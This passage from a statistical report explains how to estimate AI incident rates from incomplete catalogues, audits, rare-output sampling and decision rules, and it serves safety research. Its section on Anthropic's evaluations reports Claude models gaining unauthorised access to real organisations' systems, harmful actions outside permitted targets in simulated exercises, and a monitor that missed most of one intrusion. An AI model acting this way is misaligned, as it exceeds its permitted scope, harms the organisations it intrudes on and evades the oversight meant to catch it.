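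Knowing that a technology is widespread isn't enough to calculate an incident rate. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants. But to calculate a rate of unfair rejections, an analyst would need the number of hiring decisions that AI influences, which employers don't have to disclose and vendors don't report. For deepfakes, people haven't even agreed on what to count, which could be fake files, the people who see them, or the situations in which a deepfake could do harm.

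Santoro suggests three possible denominators for a hospital's incident rate: all outputs of an AI model, all decisions in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, or all patient encounters in which an AI system is active. A hospital with 20 harmful events in a year, 2 million outputs, 50,000 decisions and 10,000 encounters would have a rate of 0.001% per output, 0.04% per decision and 0.2% per encounter. A supplier could advertise the first rate and a critic could quote the last, and both would be right. Santoro points out that showing AI caused the harm would require a comparison with unassisted care, which none of these rates provides.

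Self-driving cars are the main exception. Companies must report certain crashes to the US road-safety regulator, and miles driven are a natural measure of exposure. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) find 537 reported crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 reported crashes per million miles even though the number of crashes nearly doubled.

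Even these denominators are partly guesswork. The industry's published mileage stopped in May 2025, so Mengesha and colleagues extrapolated from the mileage of Waymo, the largest operator. They estimated Waymo's share of the industry by averaging its share of miles (49%) and its share of crash reports (68%). Using the share of crash reports assumes that Waymo's cars crash as often per mile as everyone else's, which is part of what one would want to find out. The rate for 2025 would be about 4.4 per million miles with a share of 49%, and about 7.5 with 68%. Both are below 9.4, so the rate falls with either share, but the size of the fall depends on which is used.

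### How researchers estimate the reporting probability

Drug regulators have worked with incomplete reports for decades. Doctors and patients send them reports of suspected side effects, but most side effects go unreported. Researchers estimate the missing share by finding cases another way, such as following patients or searching medical records, and checking how many of them the regulator had received. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. In the terms used here, the median π was about 6%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 2% to 18%.

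There is little reason to think the 6% figure applies to AI incidents. A doctor usually knows which drugs a patient takes and has an official channel for reporting suspicions. A job applicant rejected by a program may not know that a program was involved, and may have no such channel. A fatal crash of a driverless car, however, is much more likely to make the news than a patient's rash. So π could be far below 6% for some AI harms and far above it for others. The method behind the figure transfers better to AI, since it only involves finding a group of incidents by some thorough means and then counting how many of them a catalogue contains.

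Mengesha and colleagues' figures on chatbots and self-harm suggest that π can be as low as 1.5 in a million. They estimate that in 2025, users in the United States had about 4 million conversations in which they sought support regarding suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them. They found 12 matching entries for that year in the AI Incident Database, but three were safety tests and three were general accounts, which leaves six individual cases.

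The 4 million figure is rough and may well be too high. OpenAI says that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. To get the 4 million, Mengesha and colleagues apply that percentage to all chatbots, along with the share of undesired answers that OpenAI's models gave in tests. But OpenAI ran those tests on "challenging" conversations, so the estimate applies a failure rate from hard cases to all such conversations. If chatbots gave undesired answers only a tenth as often in practice as in the tests, there would still have been 400,000 harmful conversations, and π would be 15 in a million.

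Most of these conversations wouldn't meet the database's admission rules anyway. Dividing the six cases by a π of 2% would give an estimate of 300 harmful conversations.

### Bounds on a trend

Comparing two years seems easier, because a constant π cancels out. Dividing the formula for one year by the formula for the year before gives

change in rate = change in count / (change in π × change in E)

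The AI Incident Database's count rose 1.55-fold from 2024 to 2025. As an illustration, assume that exposure grew between 1.5-fold and 4-fold, and that π changed by a factor of between 0.5 and 2. The change in the rate per use then lies between

1.55 / (2 × 4) ≈ 0.19

1.55 / (0.5 × 1.5) ≈ 2.1

so AI systems could have become about five times safer per use or twice as dangerous. If exposure doubled, the break-even value for π is a factor of 0.775. The rate rose only if the chance of an incident reaching the database fell by more than 22%.

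There is some evidence on exposure, although these ranges are not measurements. Mengesha and colleagues cite figures of 140 million weekly users for ChatGPT in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. If growth was steady between those dates, the average for 2025 was about 2.6 times the average for 2024. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that businesses' spending on frontier AI more than quadrupled in 2025. Neither figure measures exposure for the whole database, which also covers deepfakes, screening programs and cars. Spending is a particularly indirect measure because prices per use change.

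People who know the data disagree about whether π has risen or fallen. Atherton thinks that closer media scrutiny explains part of the rise in the count, which means a higher π. Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for an AI insurance company, recognise that attention inflates the count but suspect that growing under-reporting has the larger effect. The bounds on the incident rate depend on the direction. If π stayed the same or rose by up to a factor of 2, the rate changed by a factor of between 0.19 and 1.03, so it rose by at most 3%. If π stayed the same or fell by up to half, the factor lies between 0.39 and 2.1.

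In aviation, reporting can change independently of danger. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites research finding that news attention per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while accidents became less frequent. It also cites a study of US commercial aviation in which accidents helped to predict later voluntary reports. One bad accident can thus raise π for a while, and an analyst may mistake the extra reports for a new danger. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA, which collects voluntary aviation safety reports, states that these reports can't show how often problems occur or give a stable trend.

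Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because stable biases cancel. This is correct, but it depends entirely on the biases being stable. In their study of chatbots and self-harm, the number of relevant conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million and the number with harmful answers rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%. They label the trend "mitigating" and give that label a probability of 59% after allowing for rough margins of error.

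Mengesha and colleagues calculated the fall from OpenAI's tests, not from incident records. They multiplied the number of conversations by the share of undesired answers in those tests, so the 60% and 33% are OpenAI's test results, averaged over each year's traffic and applied to every company's chatbots. If other companies' chatbots improved more slowly than OpenAI's, the true fall was smaller.

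Incident records would have been a poor substitute. A search of the OECD's monitor found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

### Estimating unseen incidents from two catalogues

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture–recapture, can estimate π without a complete list of incidents. Suppose that one catalogue contains 200 incidents, another contains 150, and 60 appear in both. The second catalogue has captured 30% of the incidents in the first. If it has also captured 30% of all incidents, the total is

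200 × 150 / 60 = 500

Together the catalogues contain 290 different incidents, so about 210 are missing from both. The value of π is 40% for the first catalogue and 30% for the second.

The calculation assumes that an incident's presence in one catalogue makes it no more likely to be in the other. Catalogues that both rely on the news violate this assumption. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents and the press covered 500 of them. One catalogue includes 40% of the covered incidents, and the other independently includes 30%. The catalogues then contain 200 and 150 incidents and share 60, as before. The formula gives an estimate of 500, which is the number of incidents the press covered and leaves out the other 500. The estimate would be the same if there had been 10,000 incidents and the press had still covered only 500.

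An analyst can allow for this by assuming a limit on the dependence. Let α be the factor by which being in the first catalogue multiplies an incident's odds of being in the second. There are 140 incidents only in the first catalogue and 90 only in the second, so the number missing from both is

α × 140 × 90 / 60 = 210α

Under independence, α is 1, and in the example with 1,000 incidents it is about 3.4. If the analyst can defend a range of 1 to 5 for α, the total lies between 500 and 1,340, before allowing for chance. When shared sources are the main problem, α is above 1 and the simple estimate is best read as a lower limit.

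Poor matching causes the opposite error. If 15 of the 60 incidents shared by the two catalogues go unmatched, the estimate rises from 500 to 667. Automated news collection makes missed matches more likely. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the OECD's monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so later coverage of an old incident can appear as a separate event.

*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses overlapping lists to estimate that the records include 62% to 81% of migrant deaths on that route but only 53% to 72% of the fatal incidents. Incidents are evidently more likely to be reported when more people die. The model allows for factors that affect reporting by several sources at once, such as severity and weather, though some dependence between sources may remain. The paper also describes a possible error in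 the other direction. If the database lists only the first few sources that reported an incident, the sources will seem to overlap less than they do.

The method can also correct a comparison between groups. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) examines ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among US military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The recorded annual rate was 0.57 per 100,000 among those who deployed and 0.38 among those who did not, a ratio of 1.5. Adding the estimated missing cases raised the rates to 0.76 and 0.44 and the ratio to 1.7, because the records had missed a larger share of the cases among those who deployed.

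There seems to be no published estimate of this kind for AI incidents. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that on 5 May 2024 two hand-curated catalogues, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, had 905 and 657 entries. If they shared 400 incidents, the formula would give a total of about 1,490, and if they shared 200, about 2,970. Someone would first have to remove AIAAIC's entries for controversies that aren't incidents. Comparing the AI Incident Database with the OECD's monitor would be less informative, because Mengesha and colleagues think the two probably share many of their news sources. A list compiled from insurance claims or hospital records would be a better comparison for either one.

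### Anthropic's search of its own evaluations

A developer that searches its own logs can count the exposure and find incidents that no outsider has noticed. Anthropic searched its logs after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July 2026, its part in the Hugging Face attack. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six runs, a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Four of these runs affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

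Before the review, none of the three incidents was publicly known. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic had also been poorly placed to notice them, since it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had ended (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). An analyst who looked for published cases in early July would have found zero. Turning that zero into an upper limit would have required a lower limit on π, and there was no good basis for one.

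The July search was incomplete too. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, that involved one run. The July search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, and staff came across it while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

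The rate depends heavily on which numerator and denominator are used. The denominators in the last two rows of the table are invented counts of runs in which the internet connection was actually open.

| Events | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 runs found in July | 141,006 runs reviewed | 1 in 23,501 |
| 3 incidents found in July | 141,006 runs reviewed | 1 in 47,002 |
| 7 runs known by September | About 481 million transcripts | About 1 in 69 million |
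| 7 runs known by September | 10,000 connected runs (invented) | About 1 in 1,430 |
| 7 runs known by September | 1,000 connected runs (invented) | About 1 in 143 |

The rate in the third row is almost 3,000 times lower than in the first, although Anthropic had found another incident in the meantime. The larger total includes training environments, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and logs from subordinate agents, so one run may account for several transcripts. In many of these transcripts, the model had no opportunity to attack a real system. They belong in the denominator when estimating how often anything Anthropic runs ends in an attack of this kind, but not when assessing how a model behaves if someone has left a connection open by mistake.

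The answer to the second question could be much worse than the table's first three rows suggest. Anthropic later simulated hacking exercises in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and Claude Opus 5, a newer model, did so in 31%. A fixed test would probably give lower figures, because the program running the simulation tried to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often such conditions arise in real use. The rate over all runs is the chance that the conditions arise multiplied by the chance of harm when they do, so it can be low even if harm is likely once they arise.

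The numerator is uncertain as well. The July search found three of the four incidents now known, so its π was at most 75% by that count. Treating the two searches as overlapping catalogues gives

3 × 4 / 3 = 4

which would mean that no incidents remain undiscovered. But the numbers are tiny and the searches were far from independent. The same company designed both, Claude did much of the reading, and the second search took place when Anthropic already knew what the four incidents looked like. An incident that is hard for Claude to recognise could have escaped both.

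Anthropic's tests of another monitoring tool show how this could happen. The tool flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the most serious incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the tool flagged about half of the actions. The September scan found this incident again, so it can't have been completely vulnerable to the same mistake. METR may provide a more independent check, since it has agreed to investigate the incidents and has access to transcripts from outside the period when they occurred.

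## Collecting data so that less has to be assumed

So far, most of the limits on λ and π have come from judgement. A small amount of better data can often replace much of that judgement, because a few thousand cases chosen by a known process can narrow the range more than several million chosen by an unknown one.

### A random audit of 5,000 conversations

Suppose the chat service draws 5,000 conversations at random from the 9.95 million that nobody has read, and its reviewers find 2 harmful ones. The estimated rate among unread conversations is 0.04%, with 95% limits of 0.0071% at the lower end and 0.126% at the upper. Adding the 40 harmful conversations already known gives a total for the month of

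at least 40 + 0.000071 × 9,950,000 ≈ 750

at most 40 + 0.00126 × 9,950,000 ≈ 12,600

The worst-case range was 40 to 9,950,040, and assuming that λ lies between 0.5 and 20 narrowed it to 400 to 16,000. The audit gives a slightly narrower range still, without assuming anything about λ that a critic could dispute. It requires the service to read only a tenth as many conversations as it already reads, which takes 250 hours at three minutes each.

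A small audit often fails to show that the rate of harmful conversations is below a given threshold, even when it is. If the true rate is 0.04%, an audit of 5,000 conversations has a 41% chance of showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, because it must find no more than one harmful conversation to do so. An audit of 20,000 has a 94% chance. Auditing is impractical for much rarer harms, since ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about 3 million conversations, none of them harmful.

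Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly flag one harmless conversation in 1,000, they will flag about five in the audit, along with the two real cases. A second reader can recheck those seven in half an hour. Missed cases are harder to find because they are among the other 4,993 conversations. If the reviewers catch at least 80% of harmful conversations, the upper limit rises from 0.126% to about 0.157%.

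### Audits of production traffic and the privacy problem

OpenAI has begun to base some evaluations on real ChatGPT conversations. Its method, deployment simulation, uses them to predict before release how often a model will misbehave. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5 Thinking through GPT-5.4 and tracked 20 categories of undesired behaviour. Its paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that ordinary test suites may be too narrow to cover the uses in which a new model would go wrong. OpenAI still wants such suites for stress tests and for severe risks too rare to appear in traffic.

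Past traffic is not quite a random sample of future traffic, because people may use a more capable model for new tasks. Reading private conversations also intrudes on users' privacy. OpenAI limited this by removing identifying details automatically, publishing only aggregate results and analysing only the conversations of users who allow their data to be used for improving models. Even a larger sample would therefore exclude everyone who refused.

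Outsiders can't sample a company's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI found that failure rates on WildChat prompts were "surprisingly predictive" of the rates in its production data, which it estimated from roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model. This is useful evidence for the assumption that failure rates on a public test predict those in actual use. But only OpenAI can check this finding, because the production conversations are private, and it may not hold for other companies' users.

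In a test of 100,000 WildChat prompts, a failure that occurs in 0.003% of cases has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. But a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce about ten false alarms in the same test, so someone has to read the flagged answers before relying on the rate.

### Reading more of the risky conversations

A random audit spends nearly all its effort on harmless conversations. The service can instead read more of the conversations that look risky, provided that it records each conversation's chance of selection, p, and weights the results as in the earlier example with a filter:

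estimated θ = (1/N) × (sum of 1/p over the harmful conversations found)

Suppose the filter again flags 200,000 of the month's 10 million conversations. The service reads 1,000 of these at random, each of which stands for 200, and 4,000 of the other 9.8 million, each of which stands for 2,450. Reviewers find 19 harmful conversations in the flagged group and none in the other. The estimated total is

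19 × 200 + 0 × 2,450 = 3,800

or 0.038%. The table compares the resulting limits with those from other audits. Every limit that involves a random sample has at least 95% confidence.

| What the reviewers read | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 conversations chosen by an unknown process, 40 harmful | 40 | 9,950,040 |
| The same, plus 5,000 unread ones chosen at random, 2 harmful | 750 | 12,600 |
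| The same, plus 20,000 unread ones chosen at random, 8 harmful | 2,000 | 7,200 |
| 1,000 flagged conversations, 19 harmful, and 4,000 unflagged ones, none harmful | 2,500 | 14,900 |

With the same 5,000 readings, concentrating on flagged conversations more than triples the lower limit but doesn't improve the upper one. The unflagged group accounts for about 9,000 of the 14,900 in the upper limit, because finding no harm in 4,000 of its conversations can't rule out a low rate among all 9.8 million. A service should therefore read flagged conversations to prove it has a problem, and mostly unflagged ones to prove it is safe.

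Weighting still can't correct for conversations that have no chance of selection. Suppose 1 million of the 10 million belong to users who refuse to have their conversations read. Whether 100 or 500,000 of those are harmful, the reviewers find the same cases and the formula gives the same estimate. Without an assumption about these users, all 1 million could be harmful, so the total could be over 1 million. The service could narrow the range by asking a random sample of these users for permission, though those who agree may differ from those who don't. If reviewers have skipped one type of account only out of habit, giving its conversations even a tiny recorded probability of selection helps. Reading 1,000 random conversations out of a million from those accounts and finding none harmful would put the upper bound for that group at about 3,000.

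### Harmful answers that a model seldom gives

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe answer 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how common this is. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, with no attack technique added, and collected 10,000 answers to each. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, a judge program found harm for 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers, at least one was harmful for 74.0%. The same figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 1.6% and 63.9%, so the difference between the two models did not show up when each gave a single answer.

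Collecting 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive, and Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with the same kind of weighting. They draw answers from a modified, less safe version of the model, in which harmful answers are common, and weight each one by its probability under the original version divided by its probability under the modified one. For k answers to one prompt, the estimate is

(1/k) × (sum over harmful answers of P_original / P_modified)

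where each P is the probability that a version of the model gives that exact answer. Suppose the modified version gives a particular harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time. Each occurrence then has a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. If it appears 50 times in 500 answers and no other answer is harmful, the estimate is

50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, testers would have a 95% chance of seeing nothing.

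Angell and colleagues report that they could estimate probabilities of about this size from 500 samples, and that their estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But the comparison left out prompts for which ordinary sampling produced no harmful answers in 10,000 tries, which are the prompts where testers most need the method. For one prompt, the method gives a probability of about 5 in a trillion, which is too small to check by ordinary sampling.

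The judge can also make mistakes. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a prompt that never produces harm still has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 answers. Some of the 74.0% may be such errors, and weighting doesn't remove them from the estimates. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial systems rarely have. Finally, the modified model must be able to give every answer the original can, which is the requirement that every case have some chance of selection. Angell and colleagues meet it by blending some of the original model into the modified one.

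For the question of how often a model causes harm in use, the main limitation is that each estimate applies to one prompt. Write R for the estimated probability of harm from a given prompt. The risk rate, counted per prompt, is then

θ = sum over all prompts of (share of use × R)

The method gives R but not the shares of use. Those shares matter greatly because harmless-looking changes of wording can change R enormously. The prompt with a probability of 5 in a trillion was reworded in 25 ways, and the most dangerous rewording had a probability of 1.5 in 1,000.

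Angell and colleagues divided 7,725 reworded requests at random, estimated R for 30% of them and used those estimates to successfully predict the highest R among the rest. But a random division puts rewordings of the same request in both groups, so this was easier than predicting what new users will ask. Angell and colleagues suggest building a model of ordinary users' prompts as future work. Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) estimates how likely rare outputs are over a whole distribution of inputs, but only for small models and for distributions that the researchers specify exactly.

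### Forecasting the worst prompt in a larger population

A test of 1,000 prompts will probably miss the one prompt in 100,000 that is most likely to produce harm. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how dangerous that prompt will be from the most dangerous ones in the small test. They estimate the probability of harm for every test prompt, take the ten highest values and fit a line that describes how the maximum grows with the number of prompts. If p(n) is the probability of harm from the worst of n prompts, the fitted relationship is

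−log p(n) = C / n^k

where C and k come from the data. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts causes harm once in 10^6 tries and the worst of 1,000 once in 10^4. Ten times as many prompts multiplied the exponent by two thirds. If this continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will cause harm once in 10^2.67 tries (about 460), and the worst of 100,000 once in 10^1.78 (about 60). A developer who had seen no harm at all in testing could therefore expect some after release.

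Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with computer-generated requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to predict misuse at 90,000. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they make a model look safe. This happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

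The forecasts' average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the errors still averaged less than two percentage points. Jones and colleagues also mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful text as a stand-in for all harmful answers. Angell and colleagues hope to replace that stand-in with their own estimates.

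The forecast depends on two assumptions. The first is that the tail of the distribution, meaning the few most dangerous prompts, follows a pattern that statisticians call Gumbel. Gumbel is one of three patterns that extreme values tend towards under fairly general conditions, and a small test may not reach far enough into the tail to show which one applies. The second assumption is that test prompts and users' prompts come from the same distribution. The method therefore deals with a test's small size but not with biased selection, so a developer would do best to apply it to a random sample of real traffic. Even then, attackers who adapt to the model would break the second assumption, and nobody has checked the forecasts against the billions of prompts that a large product receives.

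### Positive controls

All these methods rely on a test detecting failure when it occurs. Testers can use positive controls to estimate how often it does, but a small number of trials leaves the estimate uncertain. If 18 of 20 campaigns against models known to be dangerous succeed, the detection rate is 90%, but its 95% lower limit is only 72%. One unsuccessful campaign would divide the odds that a model is dangerous by about three at that lower rate, instead of nine, assuming the earlier example's 10% success rate against acceptable models.

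Controls can test reviewers too. The chat service could add 50 conversations it knows to be harmful to the audit without telling the reviewers. If they catch 45, the service can be 95% confident that they catch at least 80% of conversations like these, the figure it needs to correct the audit's upper limit.

Testing a model exhaustively on a few prompts can also provide controls for quicker tests. Using 10,000 answers per request from Llama-3.1-8B, Angell and colleagues identified 74.0% of requests as capable of producing harm, compared with 1.6% using one answer per request. If the judge was right about these requests, the single-answer test found at most about 2% of those that could go wrong.

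Pernice and Aranguri made a similar check in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*. They ran a small model, Qwen 3 4B, 100,000 times on harmful prompts that it had refused in 100 earlier attempts, to find out which ones it would sometimes obey. Their method measures failures in blends of the model with a less safe version and extrapolates to the original. It separated the prompts the model sometimes obeyed from the rest as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs. The method can therefore rank prompts by risk, but the probabilities it assigns could still be wrong.

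A control is informative only if it resembles the failures that testers might miss. A model trained to misbehave openly is easier to catch than one that hides its behaviour, and a service's known harmful conversations include only those that somebody noticed. Detection rates measured on controls will therefore often be higher than the rates for real failures. Real incidents, such as the Mythos 5 intrusion that Anthropic's monitoring tool largely missed, make harder controls.

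### Incident reports that can support a rate

People usually design incident reporting systems to prevent repetition or to hold someone responsible, and neither purpose requires a rate. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares systems in nine US industries on seven dimensions, which include who reports, whether reporting is compulsory and what happens afterwards, but not exposure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, partly because voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents. A later CSET publication sets out what a report should contain, such as the type of incident, the severity of the harm and the people affected, but its summary doesn't mention the number of uses either.

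Companies that already log usage could report exposure fairly easily, although they may regard the figures as commercially sensitive. Each company could publish a monthly count of the conversations or agent runs each product handled, in the same units as its incident reports. This would remove the uncertainty about E but leave π unknown.

Reports should also include search effort, because without it a regulator could mistake more searching for more incidents. Suppose a company checks a random 10% of its agent runs one year and finds 10 incidents, then checks all of them the next year and finds 12. The count has risen by a fifth, but the estimated number of incidents has fallen from 100 to 12.

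Near misses provide more events to count. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. If only two severe injuries are recorded, the upper 95% limit on their expected number is about 18 times the lower limit, from chance alone. With 200 near misses, the upper limit is only about 1.3 times the lower. But near misses can be used to estimate the rate of injuries only if the ratio of near misses to injuries is known and stable, and people may be less likely to report an event that hurt nobody. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal to make reporting mandatory for deaths and other severe events but voluntary for near misses, which would give the two very different values of π.

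The most direct way to estimate π is to investigate a random sample of those who reported nothing. Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies report a total of 300 incidents. Inspectors pick 40 of the 800 silent companies at random and find 6 unreported incidents. Each of those companies stands for 20, so the estimates are

unreported incidents: 6 × 20 = 120

π = 300 / (300 + 120) ≈ 71%

If the incidents are independent, the 95% limits on π are about 56% and 85%. Forty inspections would provide the lower limit on π that an incident record lacks. Inspectors would also have to check some of the 200 companies that did report, because a company that reports one incident may leave out another.

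A high π is achievable. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimates that the US aviation regulator receives reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, through at least 11 reporting systems. But following a successful model doesn't guarantee the same result. When the US railway regulator copied aviation's confidential reporting scheme, only 23 of 800 railway companies took part.

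### What exists in law

Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. California has since followed, but McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, points out that the EU and Californian laws cover only the most serious cases. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, thinks companies don't report other incidents because a written record of harm could be used against them in court. He advises governments to start with security incidents, because reporting them is less contentious. That might produce more reports, but a count of security incidents would not give a rate for other harms.

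The U.S. House received two bills in June 2026, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026) on 18 June and the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) a week later. In July, Senator Mark Warner introduced the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), which is meant to improve the tracking of security and safety incidents.

A substitute text for the first U.S. House bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology support voluntary reporting and a national database of AI flaws. Its definition of a flaw doesn't require harm to have occurred, so the database could include some near misses. The text has no provision for collecting data on exposure or search effort from companies, and it gives the institute no power to inspect those that report nothing.

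## Deciding and reporting when only a range is known

The chat service's risk rate lies between 0.004% and 0.16% if a harmful conversation was between 0.5 and 20 times as likely as a harmless one to reach the reviewers. Suppose the month was a trial and general use would resemble it. The service must now release or delay the model, and has not yet run an audit.

A model meets a safety threshold if the whole range is below it, and exceeds the threshold if the whole range is above it. If the threshold lies within the range, we can't tell whether the model meets it. The table compares four thresholds with the worst-case bounds and with the narrower range.

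| Highest acceptable rate | Worst-case bounds (0.0004% to 99.5%) | λ between 0.5 and 20 (0.004% to 0.16%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Undecided | Met |
| 1 in 1,000 | Undecided | Undecided |
| 1 in 100,000 | Undecided | Exceeded |
| 1 in a million | Exceeded | Exceeded |

If the threshold is 1 in 1,000, the model's rate could be well below it or 60% above it, so the evidence doesn't establish whether the model is safe or unsafe. A critic who rejects the limits on λ can dispute the "met" in the last column, but must still accept that the model exceeds the threshold of 1 in a million.

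When only a range is known, people often let a default decide. A developer releases a model because there is no proof that it is dangerous, while a regulator delays it because there is no proof that it is safe. Manski criticizes a similar habit in medicine, where doctors keep an old treatment unless a trial shows that a new one is better by a statistically significant margin. Trials conventionally allow a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better, but a 10–20% chance of rejecting one that is better. Nothing about patients' welfare justifies these percentages, and they ignore how much harm each mistake would do.

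### Three rules for choosing

Suppose that each harmful conversation does 1,000 units of damage, and that each conversation users miss because of a delay costs 1 unit. Release then costs 1,000θ per conversation, which is between 0.04 and 1.6 units, while delay costs 1. Release is the better choice if θ is below 0.1%, but that value is inside the range. Three common decision rules give these results:

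| What the rule minimizes | Release | Delay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case loss | 1.6 | 1 | Delay |
| Largest regret | 0.6 | 0.96 | Release |
| Expected loss, if λ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1 | 1.2 | 1 | Delay |
| Expected loss, if λ is equally likely to be 1 or 20 | 0.42 | 1 | Release |

Planning for the worst case, which decision theorists call maximin, guarantees that the service loses no more than 1 unit per conversation. It doesn't require judging which values of λ are likely, and it suits irreversible harms. But it ignores the benefits lost by delaying. If the upper limit on θ fell to 0.101%, the service would still delay, forgoing a possible gain of 0.96 units to avoid a possible loss of 0.01. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) repeats the criticism that maximin is unreasonably pessimistic and can lead to pathological decisions. For example,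 with a test suite and no assumptions, the upper limit stays at 100% however many tests a model passes, so with these losses maximin would forbid every release.

Regret is the difference between the loss from the chosen action and the loss from the action that would have been best. If the service releases and θ is 0.16%, it loses 1.6 units where a delay would have cost 1, so its regret is 0.6. If it delays and θ is 0.004%, it loses 1 unit where release would have cost 0.04, so its regret is 0.96. Minimax regret chooses the action whose largest regret is smaller. In a choice like this one, that amounts to comparing the loss at the midpoint of the range with the cost of delay:

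(0.04 + 1.6) / 2 = 0.82

which is less than 1, so the service releases.

This rule counts both kinds of mistake and requires no probabilities, but it uses only the two ends of the range. If the lower limit on λ were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the midpoint loss would be 1.02 and the service would delay, even if hardly anyone thought such a low value likely. The decision would also reverse if a harmful conversation did more than about 1,220 units of damage.

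A Bayesian assigns a probability to each value of λ and minimizes the expected loss. The service can then use its judgement that extreme values are improbable, which the other two rules ignore. But two people with different probabilities can reach opposite decisions, as the table shows. In many problems such differences fade as data accumulate, but *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (2022) points out that they persist here, because the data never update the probabilities for the part they can't identify. Reviewing ten times as many conversations chosen in the same way would measure the sample rate more precisely but would not reduce the disagreement about λ.

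As a compromise, that paper proposes averaging over what we can learn from the data and planning for the worst case over what we can't. For the chat service, this means averaging over the chance error in the 0.08% and taking the largest loss or regret over λ. The results hardly differ from those in the table, because 50,000 conversations already determine the sample rate fairly precisely. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of the field, calls chance error "uncertainty" and a range that would remain even with unlimited data "ambiguity", which accounts for almost all of the service's problem.

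*Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment* (2024) shows that the rules generally give different answers when the data leave a range, and that the answers can also depend on how one represents the decision maker's social preferences. Manski accepts that in this situation a rule can make a choice reasonable but not optimal. The service should therefore name its rule and its costs before it knows which decision they lead to.

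### Releasing to some users, or reading more first

Minimax regret gives a different answer if the service can release the model to a share of its users. Manski's formula divides the largest regret from delay by the sum of the two largest regrets:

0.96 / (0.96 + 0.6) ≈ 0.62

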